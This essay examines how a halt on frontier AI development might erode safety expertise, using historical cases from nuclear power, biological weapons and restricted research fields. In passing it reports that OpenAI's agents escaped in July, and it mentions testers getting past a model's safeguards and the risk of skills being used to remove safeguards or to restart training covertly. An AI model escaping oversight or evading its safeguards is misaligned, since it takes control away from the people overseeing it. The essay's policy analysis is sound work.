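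A long AI halt could plausibly end this way, with some real experts but too few to staff the institutions that have to approve new systems. A timed halt would do much less damage because it would end well within most experts' careers.

### Japan

Japan's reactor shutdown is the closest parallel to an AI pause, because Japan later tried to restart its reactors. It had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident and shut them all down for inspections and upgrades. The government decided in 2012 to phase out nuclear power but reversed that decision in 2014. National Herald's *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster* reports that 15 of the 33 remaining reactors are back in operation.

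Some of the others have been idle for more than a decade. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's list of the country's reactors, *日本の原子力発電炉（運転中、建設中、計画中など）* (2026), shows that Tokai 2 had been idle for more than 15 years by August. Tomari 3, in the north, opened in December 2009 and stopped in May 2012, so it has now been idle for about six times as long as it ran.

During such a long stop, many of the people who had run the reactors left and others replaced them. At the Onagawa plant, 51 of 140 technical staff, or 36 per cent, had never operated a reactor, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Japan's nuclear power revival is threatened by a lack of workers* (2024). Japan Today's *Nuclear reactor suspensions produce inexperienced plant workers*, from 2020 or 2021, put the share without experience above 40 per cent at four plants run by three companies, including Onagawa's owner.

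Ordinary retirement could explain most of the Onagawa figure. If a plant's staff are evenly spread across 40-year careers, nobody leaves early and a newcomer replaces each retiree, then after 13.5 years without operation about 34 per cent of the staff would never have run a reactor. The same calculation gives only 25 per cent after ten years, so the plants in the earlier survey must have had an older workforce, more departures or some other reason for hiring.

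The AI safety field could reach Onagawa's proportion much sooner because it has been growing quickly. If it kept growing at the 21 per cent a year that McAleese estimated, then after two and a half years 38 per cent of its members would have joined during the halt, and after five years 61 per cent. These newcomers would have worked only with frozen models, but unlike at Onagawa, most of the veterans would still be there to teach them.

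Onagawa's owner, Tohoku Electric Power, trained its inexperienced staff on simulators, sent them to power stations that burn fuel, and assigned experienced operators to support them. It still called on-the-job experience "incredibly important", because workers need first-hand knowledge of a running reactor to notice when something is wrong.

Other companies whose plants are still idle have trained staff at the restarted ones. The Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, an industry body, coordinates this training and also tests candidates for shift supervisor. *令和７年度版原子力白書*, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's annual white paper, describes both schemes.

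AI evaluators could do something similar if developers resumed one at a time. The first developer would train a slightly stronger model while evaluators from other companies and governments worked alongside its staff. The evaluators would then return to their own organisations with recent experience before any other developer resumed. If all developers resumed at once, no evaluators would have that experience beforehand.

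The white paper also shows why headcounts can mislead. The number of people working in Japan's nuclear industry has been rising slightly. Yet about 70 per cent of companies in an industry survey said the shutdown had affected their ability to maintain technical skills and pass them on, and only 18 per cent said they had enough people. A government that monitored an AI halt by counting safety staff could miss a similar loss of skills.

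In Japan, craftspeople lost much more practice than engineers did. *原子力人材育成の現状と今後の課題* (2025), a briefing by Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, estimates that about 80,000 people work in the country's nuclear industry, 13,100 of them at the utilities. Engineers have had plenty to do, because plants needed safety upgrades before they could restart and manufacturers were designing new types of reactor. Welders and other craftspeople lost their main source of practice when companies stopped building new plants, and some suppliers left the industry.

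The engineers had work because utilities hoped to restart their reactors and sell electricity again, so they paid for upgrades. An AI halt with a set end date would give companies a similar reason to keep safety teams busy preparing for the next model. An open-ended halt would do so only if companies believed it would end. These Japanese figures don't show whether inexperienced crews made the restarted reactors less safe.

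### Ageing and weak demand

Some of the losses would have happened without a phase-out. Germany's senior regulators would have retired anyway, and the number of Italian nuclear engineering graduates peaked several years before the referendum. Panella adds that universities in almost every country had severely cut their nuclear programmes over the previous two decades because student numbers and funding were falling.

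Some causes of Japan's shortage of craftspeople are unrelated to reactors. The country's technical high schools produce fewer than half as many graduates as they did 50 years ago, and more of those graduates now go on to further study. One company that makes large reactor valves relied on 11 workshops to make wooden patterns for its castings. Three have closed because their craftsmen were ageing or had no successors, and four more expect to have nobody to take over.

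A shortage of staff is also weak evidence of lost expertise, because a growing industry can run short of workers without losing any skills. The Japanese briefing reports that France, which still relies heavily on nuclear power, expects to need 330,000 nuclear workers within ten years, up from 220,000 in 2023. Employers there will have to compete for recruits even if current workers keep all their skills.

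Phase-outs seem to have done more to weaken recruitment than to drive out experienced people. The clearest evidence comes from Germany, where few specialists left but the authorities struggled to find trained replacements. The AI safety field is younger, so retirement would do less damage in the first decade of a halt. But the field has depended on rapid growth, and a loss of recruits would affect it almost at once.

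### Whether dismantling and regulation keep expertise alive

Dismantling and regulation preserved a good deal of nuclear expertise, partly because the law kept specialists funded after the reactors stopped earning revenue. German operators must dismantle their plants at their own expense and pay the states for supervising the work. Italy funds dismantling through a levy on electricity sales.

An AI company would have no comparable bill, because switching off a model would cost almost nothing and leave no radioactive waste to guard. But a government could charge the company for independent supervision for as long as the model stayed in use. These fees would fund evaluators without requiring anyone to train a stronger model.

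Dismantling reactors also changes what specialists know. The German ministry notes that fuel handling and severe accidents become less relevant to supervisors as dismantling proceeds. ISIN's recent agreements with Italian universities mostly concern radiation protection, and none lists reactor design among its main topics. These priorities make sense for a country with closed reactors, but they give specialists little practice in judging a new reactor.

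The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has long worried about who will replace the present experts. Its steering committee, in a statement quoted by Panella, urged governments to support large international research programmes that attract students, "whether or not they choose to utilize nuclear power". In an open-ended AI halt, the equivalent would be a research programme that good students wanted to join even if they never expected to work on a stronger model.

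## What became of biological weapons scientists and of the ability to judge the threat

Reactor inspectors' skills pose little danger after a phase-out, but the people best able to tell whether a rival is building biological weapons are often people who have built them. A government that keeps such a team after closing its programme keeps the ability to create the threat as well as to judge it. One can infer that an AI halt would raise a similar problem, since it would need people who know how to make a model behave dangerously.

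### Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and confined American research to defence, such as immunisation. Two Army sites lost their main task as a result, a large research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a smaller complex at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. The Army offered their specialised laboratories and experienced staff to civilian agencies. A 1972 GAO audit, *Problems Associated With Converting Defense Research Facilities To Meet Different Needs*, explains why one team found a new employer and the other broke up.

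Pine Bluff had about 300 staff. In January 1971 the Food and Drug Administration asked for the site to set up a centre for testing the safety of food and drugs. It had a research plan and the money to start, and it intended to employ all the scientists and technicians and most of the other staff. They could move across gradually while the Army cleared out the weapons work.

Fort Detrick had 1,792 civilian staff. The federal health department was interested in the site but had no firm plan for it. The department did not want to be landlord of a site that would cost about $6 million to run, and it disliked the association with germ warfare. In late 1970 Congress considered giving the department $15 million for the conversion, then dropped the idea to allow more planning. Nixon announced in October 1971 that Fort Detrick would become a centre for cancer research. By December only 570 of the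 staff were left, 147 of them in research. The cancer centre opened in June 1972 under a private contractor, according to DeVine's *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years*.

Scientific advisers had urged the government to give the researchers a new mission while they were still a team. GAO recommended that in such cases the budget office consider paying to keep the workforce together until a new employer's plans were ready. At Fort Detrick, 23 months passed between Nixon's two announcements, and most of the specialists had left by the second.

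A Navy laboratory in San Francisco lost its chance much faster. The health department expressed interest in it in June 1969 but gave up by August because so much of the staff and equipment had gone. If an AI company dismissed its safety team during a halt, the team could scatter just as quickly, even if a public institute planned to hire everyone on it once it had a budget.

### The expert the FBI called

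Some of Fort Detrick's knowledge survived because a few people stayed on to do defensive work. One was Bill Patrick, who had run product development for the weapons programme. *Germs*, a book about biological weapons, describes how the FBI flew Patrick to Oregon in late 1985 to examine a religious cult's compound after an outbreak of illness. Patrick found an incubator for growing germs, thought it odd for a health clinic to own one, and sensed that the cult was to blame.

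Patrick could still make that judgement 16 years after the programme ended, but the country was no longer producing people with the same experience. The anthrax letters of 2001 showed that the United States was short of people, facilities and procedures for assessing such threats, according to Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency planners. Two years later, the Partnership for Public Service's *Homeland Insecurity* warned that the federal biodefence workforce was ageing and that agencies were struggling to hire. The 1969 closure can explain only part of this, because three decades had passed and the shortages included medical staff who would never have worked on weapons.

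The Department of Homeland Security set up a laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, to study what an attacker could do. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) describes such research as controversial, because the public knows little about how the laboratory does it and experts disagree widely about how much harm the research could cause. During an AI halt, a safety team that trained a dangerous model to learn how to recognise one would probably meet the same suspicion.

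A government can also lose its experts without giving up weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration. After cuts and reorganisations under President Trump, at times nobody there worked solely on the subject. The people filling in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. The White House says it is strengthening the policy it inherited.

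OpenAI has briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. A government with few specialists of its own has to take much of such a briefing on trust. If it had to rely on AI companies to tell it when a halt could safely end, it would have to take much of that advice on trust too.

Arnold and Mauroni, who both have long experience of chemical and biological weapons policy, also complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026) that expertise is shrinking. They argue that as the government closed offices, stopped reports and cancelled conferences, speculation about AI-enabled bioweapons crowded out analysis of the weapons that countries already have. Former officials quoted by the Inquirer fear that the government is unprepared for what AI might do, while Arnold and Mauroni think claims about what it might do go far beyond the evidence.

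Both complaints could be right. Without enough people who can judge threats well, a government can overlook a real danger and also spend money on an imaginary one. If a government lost its AI evaluators during a halt, it might approve a dangerous model or keep refusing a safe one, with little way of knowing which mistake it was making.

### Where the Soviet scientists went

The Soviet programme was far larger than the American one. *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology, cites an estimate by Kenneth Alibek, a former senior manager, that about 70,000 scientists and technicians worked on it. Some 40,000 people, about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers, worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and ordered officials to dismantle it. The Russian economy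 was collapsing, and many institutes stopped paying their staff.

The institutes shrank quickly, but they lost junior people faster than senior ones. A research centre at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost 54 per cent of its staff between 1990 and 1996 but only 28 per cent of its scientists with doctorates. Some directors dismissed junior scientists and technicians to keep their best people. This protected expertise in the short run but removed people who might later have replaced the senior scientists.

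Western governments feared that the scientists would sell their skills abroad. Senior scientists earned about $100 a month when their institutes paid them at all, and Iran was offering some of them up to $5,000, but most refused. Russian scientists told the New York Times that at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran. A Pentagon adviser estimated that about 300 Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, including to the United States and Europe, or roughly 3 per cent of its scientists and engineers. Nobody knew how many of the 300 had gone to countries that wanted biological weapons.

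The article suggests that few Russians wanted to leave their families and friends for an unfamiliar country, even for much more money. But many left their field. *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reports that tens of thousands of Russian weapons specialists left their laboratories to look for better-paid work, and that few sold secrets.

Counts of emigrants leave out scientists who helped foreign programmes without moving abroad. Some may have worked for these programmes by email and fax, or sold documents. Russian institutions were also training foreign specialists in Russia (Parrish and Robinson, 2000). In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

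The Russian experience suggests that AI researchers are unlikely to join covert projects in large numbers, since even unpaid weapons scientists mostly changed careers or stayed put. It is less reassuring about the risk of a few researchers helping such projects, because an AI researcher could advise one from home far more easily than a Russian biologist could by fax, and inspectors watching for emigration would not notice.

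### What the grants bought

The main Western response was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which MIRI's draft agreement on AI cites as a precedent. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992, and it began funding projects in Moscow in 1994. A sister centre in Ukraine followed a year later. Scientists proposed peaceful research, their own government approved the proposal, and a foreign government chose whether to fund it. The centres paid the scientists directly, so their institutes could not keep the money.

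GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports that a senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. American reviewers rejected projects that might help weapons development, such as a rocket designed to launch several satellites, which might also have been able to launch several warheads. They also favoured projects in which at least half the scientists were former senior weapons scientists.

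By the end of 2000 the United States had funded projects that employed about 9,700 senior scientists. Estimates of the total ran from 30,000 to 75,000, so the projects had reached between 13 and 32 per cent of them. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American projects spent four and a half months or less on them, and auditors could not check what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the projects did not reach their scientists.

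Biologists also had to wait, because the ISTC concentrated at first on nuclear and missile experts. By 1996 only 4 per cent of its projects involved former biological weapons specialists, though it later reached many more. *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (National Research Council, 2013) reports that the ISTC spent more than $860 million on projects with about 74,000 participants. This included $234 million on the life sciences, where it reached about 10,000 experts. That averages roughly $11,600 per participant and $23,400 per life scientist over nearly two decades, including equipment and overheads.

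A parallel programme at the US Department of Energy, mostly for nuclear scientists, did worse under audit. The department said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists and helped create 2,790 lasting jobs in private companies. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 projects with about 6,450 paid participants and found that more than half claimed no weapons experience. Of the participants, 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The department counted 350 new jobs at one institute, but the institute's officials could account for only 160, most of them part-time.

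Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Congressman John Dingell asked whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists, according to the environmental group Bellona (2008). GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (May 2001), an earlier audit of a programme for Russia's closed nuclear cities, found that most of the scientists paid by that programme still worked on Russian weapons and drew a state salary for doing so.

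Paying young recruits was a waste of money or worse for a programme meant to stop old weapons scientists from selling their skills, but it would have been a success for one meant to keep a field of science alive. Anyone designing a retention programme for AI would have to choose between these aims. To keep people out of covert projects, the programme should pay former frontier researchers and could let the numbers shrink as they retired. To have enough experts when the halt ended, it would also have to bring in newcomers.

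The grants also continued after the emergency had passed. By 2007 a senior Russian official had told GAO that Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk, but the Energy Department had no plan for ending its programme. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC and did so in 2015. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* lists some of Moscow's reasons: most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died, funding for science had recovered, and officials feared espionage. Russian scientists still wanted the centre but no longer had the influence to save it. Soviet physicists had once helped persuade their government to sign the 1963 test ban, so arms control also lost some of its best advocates as the profession declined.

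### Asking the scientists

The best evidence on whether grants changed anyone's mind comes from a survey by Deborah Ball, a security analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. They questioned more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. The atomic energy ministry refused them access to its institutes, so the sample left out the core of the nuclear weapons complex.

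Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, report that about a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed would consider working in a state the United States considered dangerous. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, gives the share as 21 per cent and lists the countries as Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea. Half the sample had received Western grants. Of these, 12 per cent would consider such a move, compared with 25 per cent of those who had applied without success or never applied. (These figures don't quite match the overall share, since two equal groups at 12 and 25 per cent would average 18.5 per cent.) Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian ones, and 61 per cent of respondents said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists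 to do more non-military work.

Ball concluded that "the programs work". They may have, but the grants were not given out at random. A scientist with a strong reputation and foreign contacts was more likely to win one, and probably had better options than Iran anyway. The State Department's ISTC programme also paid for the survey, which was meant to evaluate that programme's effects. If the grants caused the whole difference of 13 percentage points, at the ISTC's average of $11,600 per participant they cost about $90,000 for each scientist who stopped considering a move. That would be cheap, but it is the most favourable estimate the survey can support.

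A fifth of the sample said they would consider going to one of the four countries, but few people are known to have gone. A poll that asked AI researchers whether they would consider joining a covert project would probably overstate the danger in the same way.

Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing to go than those who had not. Older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were less willing. If AI researchers are similar, a programme that paid only former frontier staff would miss people in neighbouring fields who were just as open to an offer.

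### South Africa's Project Coast

South Africa had no such grants for the staff of Project Coast, its secret chemical and biological weapons programme. A military doctor, Wouter Basson, ran it from 1981 through a network of front companies. When the government wound it up in the early 1990s, as apartheid ended, its scientists had to find new work on their own. Basson made trips to Libya that alarmed the American and British governments, and in 1995 Nelson Mandela's government put him back on the military payroll, largely to watch him. A court acquitted him of criminal charges in 2002.

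In the same year Daan Goosen, who had once run the programme's main biological laboratory, offered American officials material from it in return for money and permission for himself and some colleagues to emigrate, but they turned him down. These are the best-known careers from the programme and may not be typical. But the people who caused most concern were managers who knew how the whole programme fitted together, and the state dealt with that concern in Basson's case by giving him a job.

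### Whether a few emigrants would be enough

The effect of a few departures depends on how much expertise one person can take with them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that most people overestimate this. She studied past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that a state can gather the right information and experts and still fail to develop weapons. Her later book of the same name, which draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet scientists, describes weapons development as slow, expensive work that rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they spend.

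Much of the difficulty lies in how scientists share their methods and learn from one another, according to a summary of her views from George Mason University (2024). Skill in civilian biology does not easily transfer to weapons. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough without the staff's accumulated experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar argument about nuclear weapons. This reliance on experience makes the fear of brain drain look exaggerated, because a biologist who moved abroad alone would leave behind the colleagues whose knowledge made the work succeed.

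One person can still matter a lot to a group that already has most of the skills. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often couldn't build one without hiring someone from the group. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. Pakistan, by contrast, reportedly received nuclear bomb blueprints from China in 1982, but they seem to have done little to speed up its programme.

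A covert AI project would probably be more like Tuve's laboratory than like a country starting a weapons programme from nothing. Plenty of engineers can already train small models, and someone who had worked on large ones could tell them which problems to expect. Standard tools may further reduce the expertise they need. Dennis notes that a now-routine method of copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, until manufacturers automated it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to such arguments that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs adds that people have predicted since the 1980s that one technology after another would make biological weapons easy to develop, and that the record of past programmes doesn't support those predictions.

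Some conservative members of Congress objected that money for joint research with former Soviet laboratories could help Russia keep its weapons teams intact. That objection is stronger if expertise is held mainly by teams. The United States made the problem more serious by preferring projects with many senior weapons scientists, which kept those scientists working together.

Anne Harrington, who coordinated this work at the State Department, answered that Russia would go on studying dangerous diseases anyway, so it was better to steer its scientists towards peaceful research. The projects also let American scientists into laboratories that had been top secret, which seems the best argument for the grants. The West was paying partly to learn what the Soviet programme had been able to do, and it could not have learned that from experts who had scattered.

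### How far the dilemma applies to AI evaluators

People who evaluate AI also have dangerous skills, but most of them could do less to undermine a halt than a weapons designer could do to undermine a weapons ban. An evaluator who is good at getting past a model's safeguards could help criminals misuse a frozen model, which would be serious but would not produce a stronger model. Breaking a halt would take people who know how to run very large training runs.

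| Group | What a halt would need them for | How someone could misuse their skill |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Finding the most dangerous things a model can do | Getting past the safeguards on frozen models |
| Security staff | Protecting models from theft | Stealing a model |
| Alignment researchers | Changing how a model behaves through training | Removing safeguards, or making a model more capable |
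| Former capability researchers | Recognising problems in large training runs | Restarting frontier training in secret |

A government could therefore pay evaluators to stay in practice with fairly little risk. The risk would rise if it also moved thousands of capability researchers into safety work to enlarge the field. Whole teams kept together would settle in faster, but they would also be ready to resume frontier training at short notice. Splitting them up would reduce that danger but waste some of their knowledge.

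Evaluators may not need experience of the banned work the way Patrick did. The testers at Britain's AI Security Institute who got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours had not trained the model. Inspectors searching for a covert project would be more like Patrick, because they would have to sense from a data centre's records that something was out of place. Former capability researchers would be best at that job, but a halt of several decades would outlast their careers.

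## Where researchers go when their research is restricted

Most former Soviet weapons scientists stayed in Russia, but secrecy made their careers hard to follow. Civilian scientists are easier to track, because they put their addresses on their papers and answer surveys. When their research is restricted, they can wait, switch to another subject or move to a place that still allows it. Their choices give some idea of what AI researchers might do in a halt, though this is an inference from other fields.

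### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might escape from a laboratory carrying new genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer. No law required scientists to comply, but they seem to have complied. In February 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter rules for riskier experiments.

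The halt lasted about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment, so biologists had little reason to leave the field. For some of the riskier experiments, the new rules required bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so this safety problem had to be solved before biologists could resume that research. A team under Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama built a strain that met the requirement.

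An AI halt could give capability researchers the same reason to work on safety that Curtiss had, if developers could resume once they met a known standard. But AI researchers have no agreed test for whether a system meets such a standard, while Curtiss could test his bacteria.

A few biologists travelled abroad to get round the rules that followed. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to Porton Down, a British military research site, for a few weeks to try to clone the human insulin gene. American rules required a high-security laboratory for the work, and the team couldn't get one at home.

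### Stem cells after 2001

On 9 August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed. They could still work on new lines with private or state money, but often had to set up a separate laboratory.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much the policy reduced American stem cell research. They took 16 important early papers on stem cells and counted how often American and foreign authors cited them each year. They then did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, because that field was equally new and fashionable but unaffected by the policy.

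The second field shows what would probably have happened without the policy. Suppose American and foreign citations to the RNA papers both doubled. If foreign citations to the stem-cell papers also doubled but American ones rose by only 20 per cent, American research would be at 1.2 ÷ 2, or 60 per cent, of its expected level. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

By this measure, American output was 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below it on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The recovery began before much state money had arrived. Output from researchers at the top 25 universities recovered almost completely, and the shortfall was smaller for papers with foreign co-authors than for purely American ones. Furman and colleagues think that leading scientists found other funding and that some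 kept going by working with people in less restrictive countries.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall loss. American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of the world's papers on these cells up to 2010, the same share as for RNA interference. This is compatible with a severe early fall, because the field was tiny when the policy did most damage. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the five years after the first major one, so the early fall hardly shows in the total.

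Neither study counts people, so their figures can't distinguish a scientist who left from one who stayed but did less. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California said he was limiting his effort in the field because private fundraising took so much time. Others could move to adult or animal stem cells, which the federal government still funded. Furman and colleagues considered this switch so likely that they did not use those fields as their main comparison.

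AI safety researchers could make a similar switch in a halt, from the next model they had planned to study to a frozen one.

### What scientists said and what they did

Many American stem-cell scientists said they might move. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed 365 of them in autumn 2005 and 1,029 other biomedical researchers a few months later. Among laboratory heads, 34 per cent of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 per cent of the others. Stem-cell scientists in states that restricted the research rated their chance of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after controlling for age, tenure and general differences between states.

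Only 35 per cent of the stem-cell scientists Levine contacted replied, and those thinking of moving may have been more likely to reply. The sample also included many scientists who had never worked with human embryonic cells.

Levine's *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), found that heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts in other fields to have received a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About a third of all offers to stem-cell scientists came from California, where voters had approved $3 billion for the research in November 2004. A reader pointed out that scientists in a fashionable field get more offers anyway.

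The addresses on researchers' papers show no clear wave of emigration. Among scientists who moved to another city, the share going abroad rose briefly in 2003, but the rise was small enough to be due to chance. The share moving to California rose from about 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006, then fell back to 7 per cent, which is normal for the life sciences. Most of the scientists working on human embryonic cells were already in states that supported the research and tended to stay there.

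Levine also asked what would matter most in deciding whether to move. Among laboratory heads, 37 per cent chose the network of collaborators at the new institution, and only 15 per cent chose state funding for stem-cell research. If AI safety researchers have similar priorities, keeping a good group together might keep them from leaving as effectively as paying them more.

### Virologists and the gain-of-function pauses

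Gain-of-function research changes a virus in ways that can make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. In January 2012, after two teams doing this work had made bird flu spread between ferrets, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The pause lasted a year because governments needed more time to write safety rules. This suggests that even a halt with a fixed end date can overrun when researchers and officials have to agree on how to resume.

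In October 2014, the US government paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, and lifted the pause in December 2017. Some of the MERS researchers had been adapting the virus to infect mice so that they could test treatments. The pause covered this safety work because its methods resembled those of the research it was meant to stop. A broad ban on AI research might stop safety work for the same reason.

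No one seems to have tracked the careers of the people on the other 11 projects. The numbers would be too small to support firm conclusions anyway, and many of the senior virologists had other grants.

A new pause began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and suspended it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis, and the September deadline passed without a policy.

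### The cancelled Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator. In October 1993 Congress cancelled it, with about a quarter of the tunnel dug. The project had about 2,100 scientists, engineers, technicians and other staff, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). Congress set aside $640 million for an orderly shutdown. Dismissed employees could get up to 90 days' pay and help with moving, according to AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993), but the law offered them nothing to keep them in physics.

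*Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (Physics Today, 1995) reports that the last of the laboratory's 190 physicists with doctorates left in June 1995. About half had found work outside the field, according to an estimate made a year after the cancellation. One who joined a consulting firm and then worked on computer systems for an investment company said it had been hard to get employers to understand his skills. Another was teaching himself to program while hoping for a permanent job in physics. These records cover less than a tenth of the staff, and nobody seems to have tracked the engineers and technicians.

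Losing half is less unusual than it sounds, because particle physics always loses many of its people. *Benefits to the U.S. from Physicists Working at Accelerators Overseas* (2013) gives a rule of thumb that half of graduate students go on to a postdoctoral post in the field, and half of those get a permanent job in it. So about three-quarters of students eventually leave. The cancellation was worse than these usual losses because it pushed out people who already had positions, and did so within about a year.

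Physicists with secure posts elsewhere fared much better. The Harvard Crimson reported that most of the Harvard professors involved could go back to other projects, while two engineers lost their jobs. During an AI halt, a safety researcher at a university could probably turn to other projects too, but one at a company that had lost its main source of income might be laid off.

The damage to recruitment may have lasted longer. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) quotes a particle physicist who said, a decade after the cancellation, that graduate students were "staying away in droves". In a 2001 survey reported in *Young Physicists' Forum*, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents thought the field was keeping enough physicists. Some respondents to another survey that year, *Results of the Survey on the Future of HEP*, blamed the cancellation for young people leaving. But the first survey found that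 the main reason was a shortage of permanent jobs, which particle physics would have had even without the cancellation.

The Super Collider also shows how hard it can be to absorb people from a shrinking field. As the Cold War ended, the project recruited many engineers from the defence industry. Riordan (2016), a historian of the project, describes serious clashes between the engineers and the physicists over how to manage it, and says that having engineers at senior levels put off established physicists who might have joined. Capability researchers know far more about AI safety than those engineers knew about particle physics, but a safety field that suddenly took in hundreds of them might still lose some of its own people.

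### AI researchers change employers easily

AI researchers have much better prospects than the physicists had. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that about a third of OpenAI's recruits had left within two years, compared with a fifth of Anthropic's. OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. These figures cover all kinds of technical staff and predate Anthropic's stock market listing.

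The best-known people to leave OpenAI's safety teams mostly stayed in AI. When OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led the team, went to Anthropic to do similar work. His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, started the AI Futures Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April, set up an investment fund. More recently, Joe Benton, who worked on *TASTE*, moved from Anthropic to METR.

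The well-known researchers who left may not be typical, and nobody seems to have published a full count of where the others went. The well-known ones also left while the industry was booming. Leike could take his research to a competitor with frontier models and plenty of money, but a general halt would remove much of that advantage.

### The debate about quitting

In 2026 some people in the field argued that safety researchers should leave frontier developers. They said safety teams prevent the minor disasters that would persuade the public to support a pause, or make dangerous models look safer than they are. The argument gained support after OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

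A defender of staying at AI companies replied that the next disaster might kill people, and that warnings would come from less careful companies anyway. He added that a pause is meant to give time for safety work, and that discouraging newcomers from training with the companies' researchers now could leave fewer people able to use that time. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he runs a programme that places many of its graduates at the companies. A critic answered that people learn little at AI companies that would help with the hardest alignment problems and could learn more elsewhere, but conceded that other organisations have few places.

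Some researchers also stay at frontier developers for the computing power. One researcher in the debate said the most exciting experiments would cost tens of millions of dollars per attempt on rented chips, which few other employers could afford. If a halt freed computing power at the companies and they let safety teams use it, researchers who want to run such experiments would have a strong reason to stay.

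Most of the people who favoured quitting did not want to leave safety work. They discussed moving to independent groups, exposing wrongdoing or campaigning for a pause, and one suggested rejoining any company that began to act responsibly. A member of OpenAI's alignment team who disagreed with them still thought that anyone who doubted the value of their work there had many good alternatives. People who care enough to argue about the subject online may not be typical, but their views suggest that someone who resigns in protest at an AI race might be willing to work on safety during a halt.

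One commenter expected that within 3 to 24 months, employees would lose all the leverage they get from threatening to resign, because companies would no longer need more employees. If that is right, developers will also have less reason to compete for safety staff, whether or not there is a halt.

### A pledge to stop work together

Another proposal from 2026 would have researchers at seven American and Chinese companies promise to stop capability work for a set number of months, but only if enough colleagues across the industry promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety projects. An anonymous survey would first gauge how many people would join and on what terms. The proposer thought that even a pledge that never took effect would carry more weight than an open letter, because signing it would commit people to a real sacrifice.

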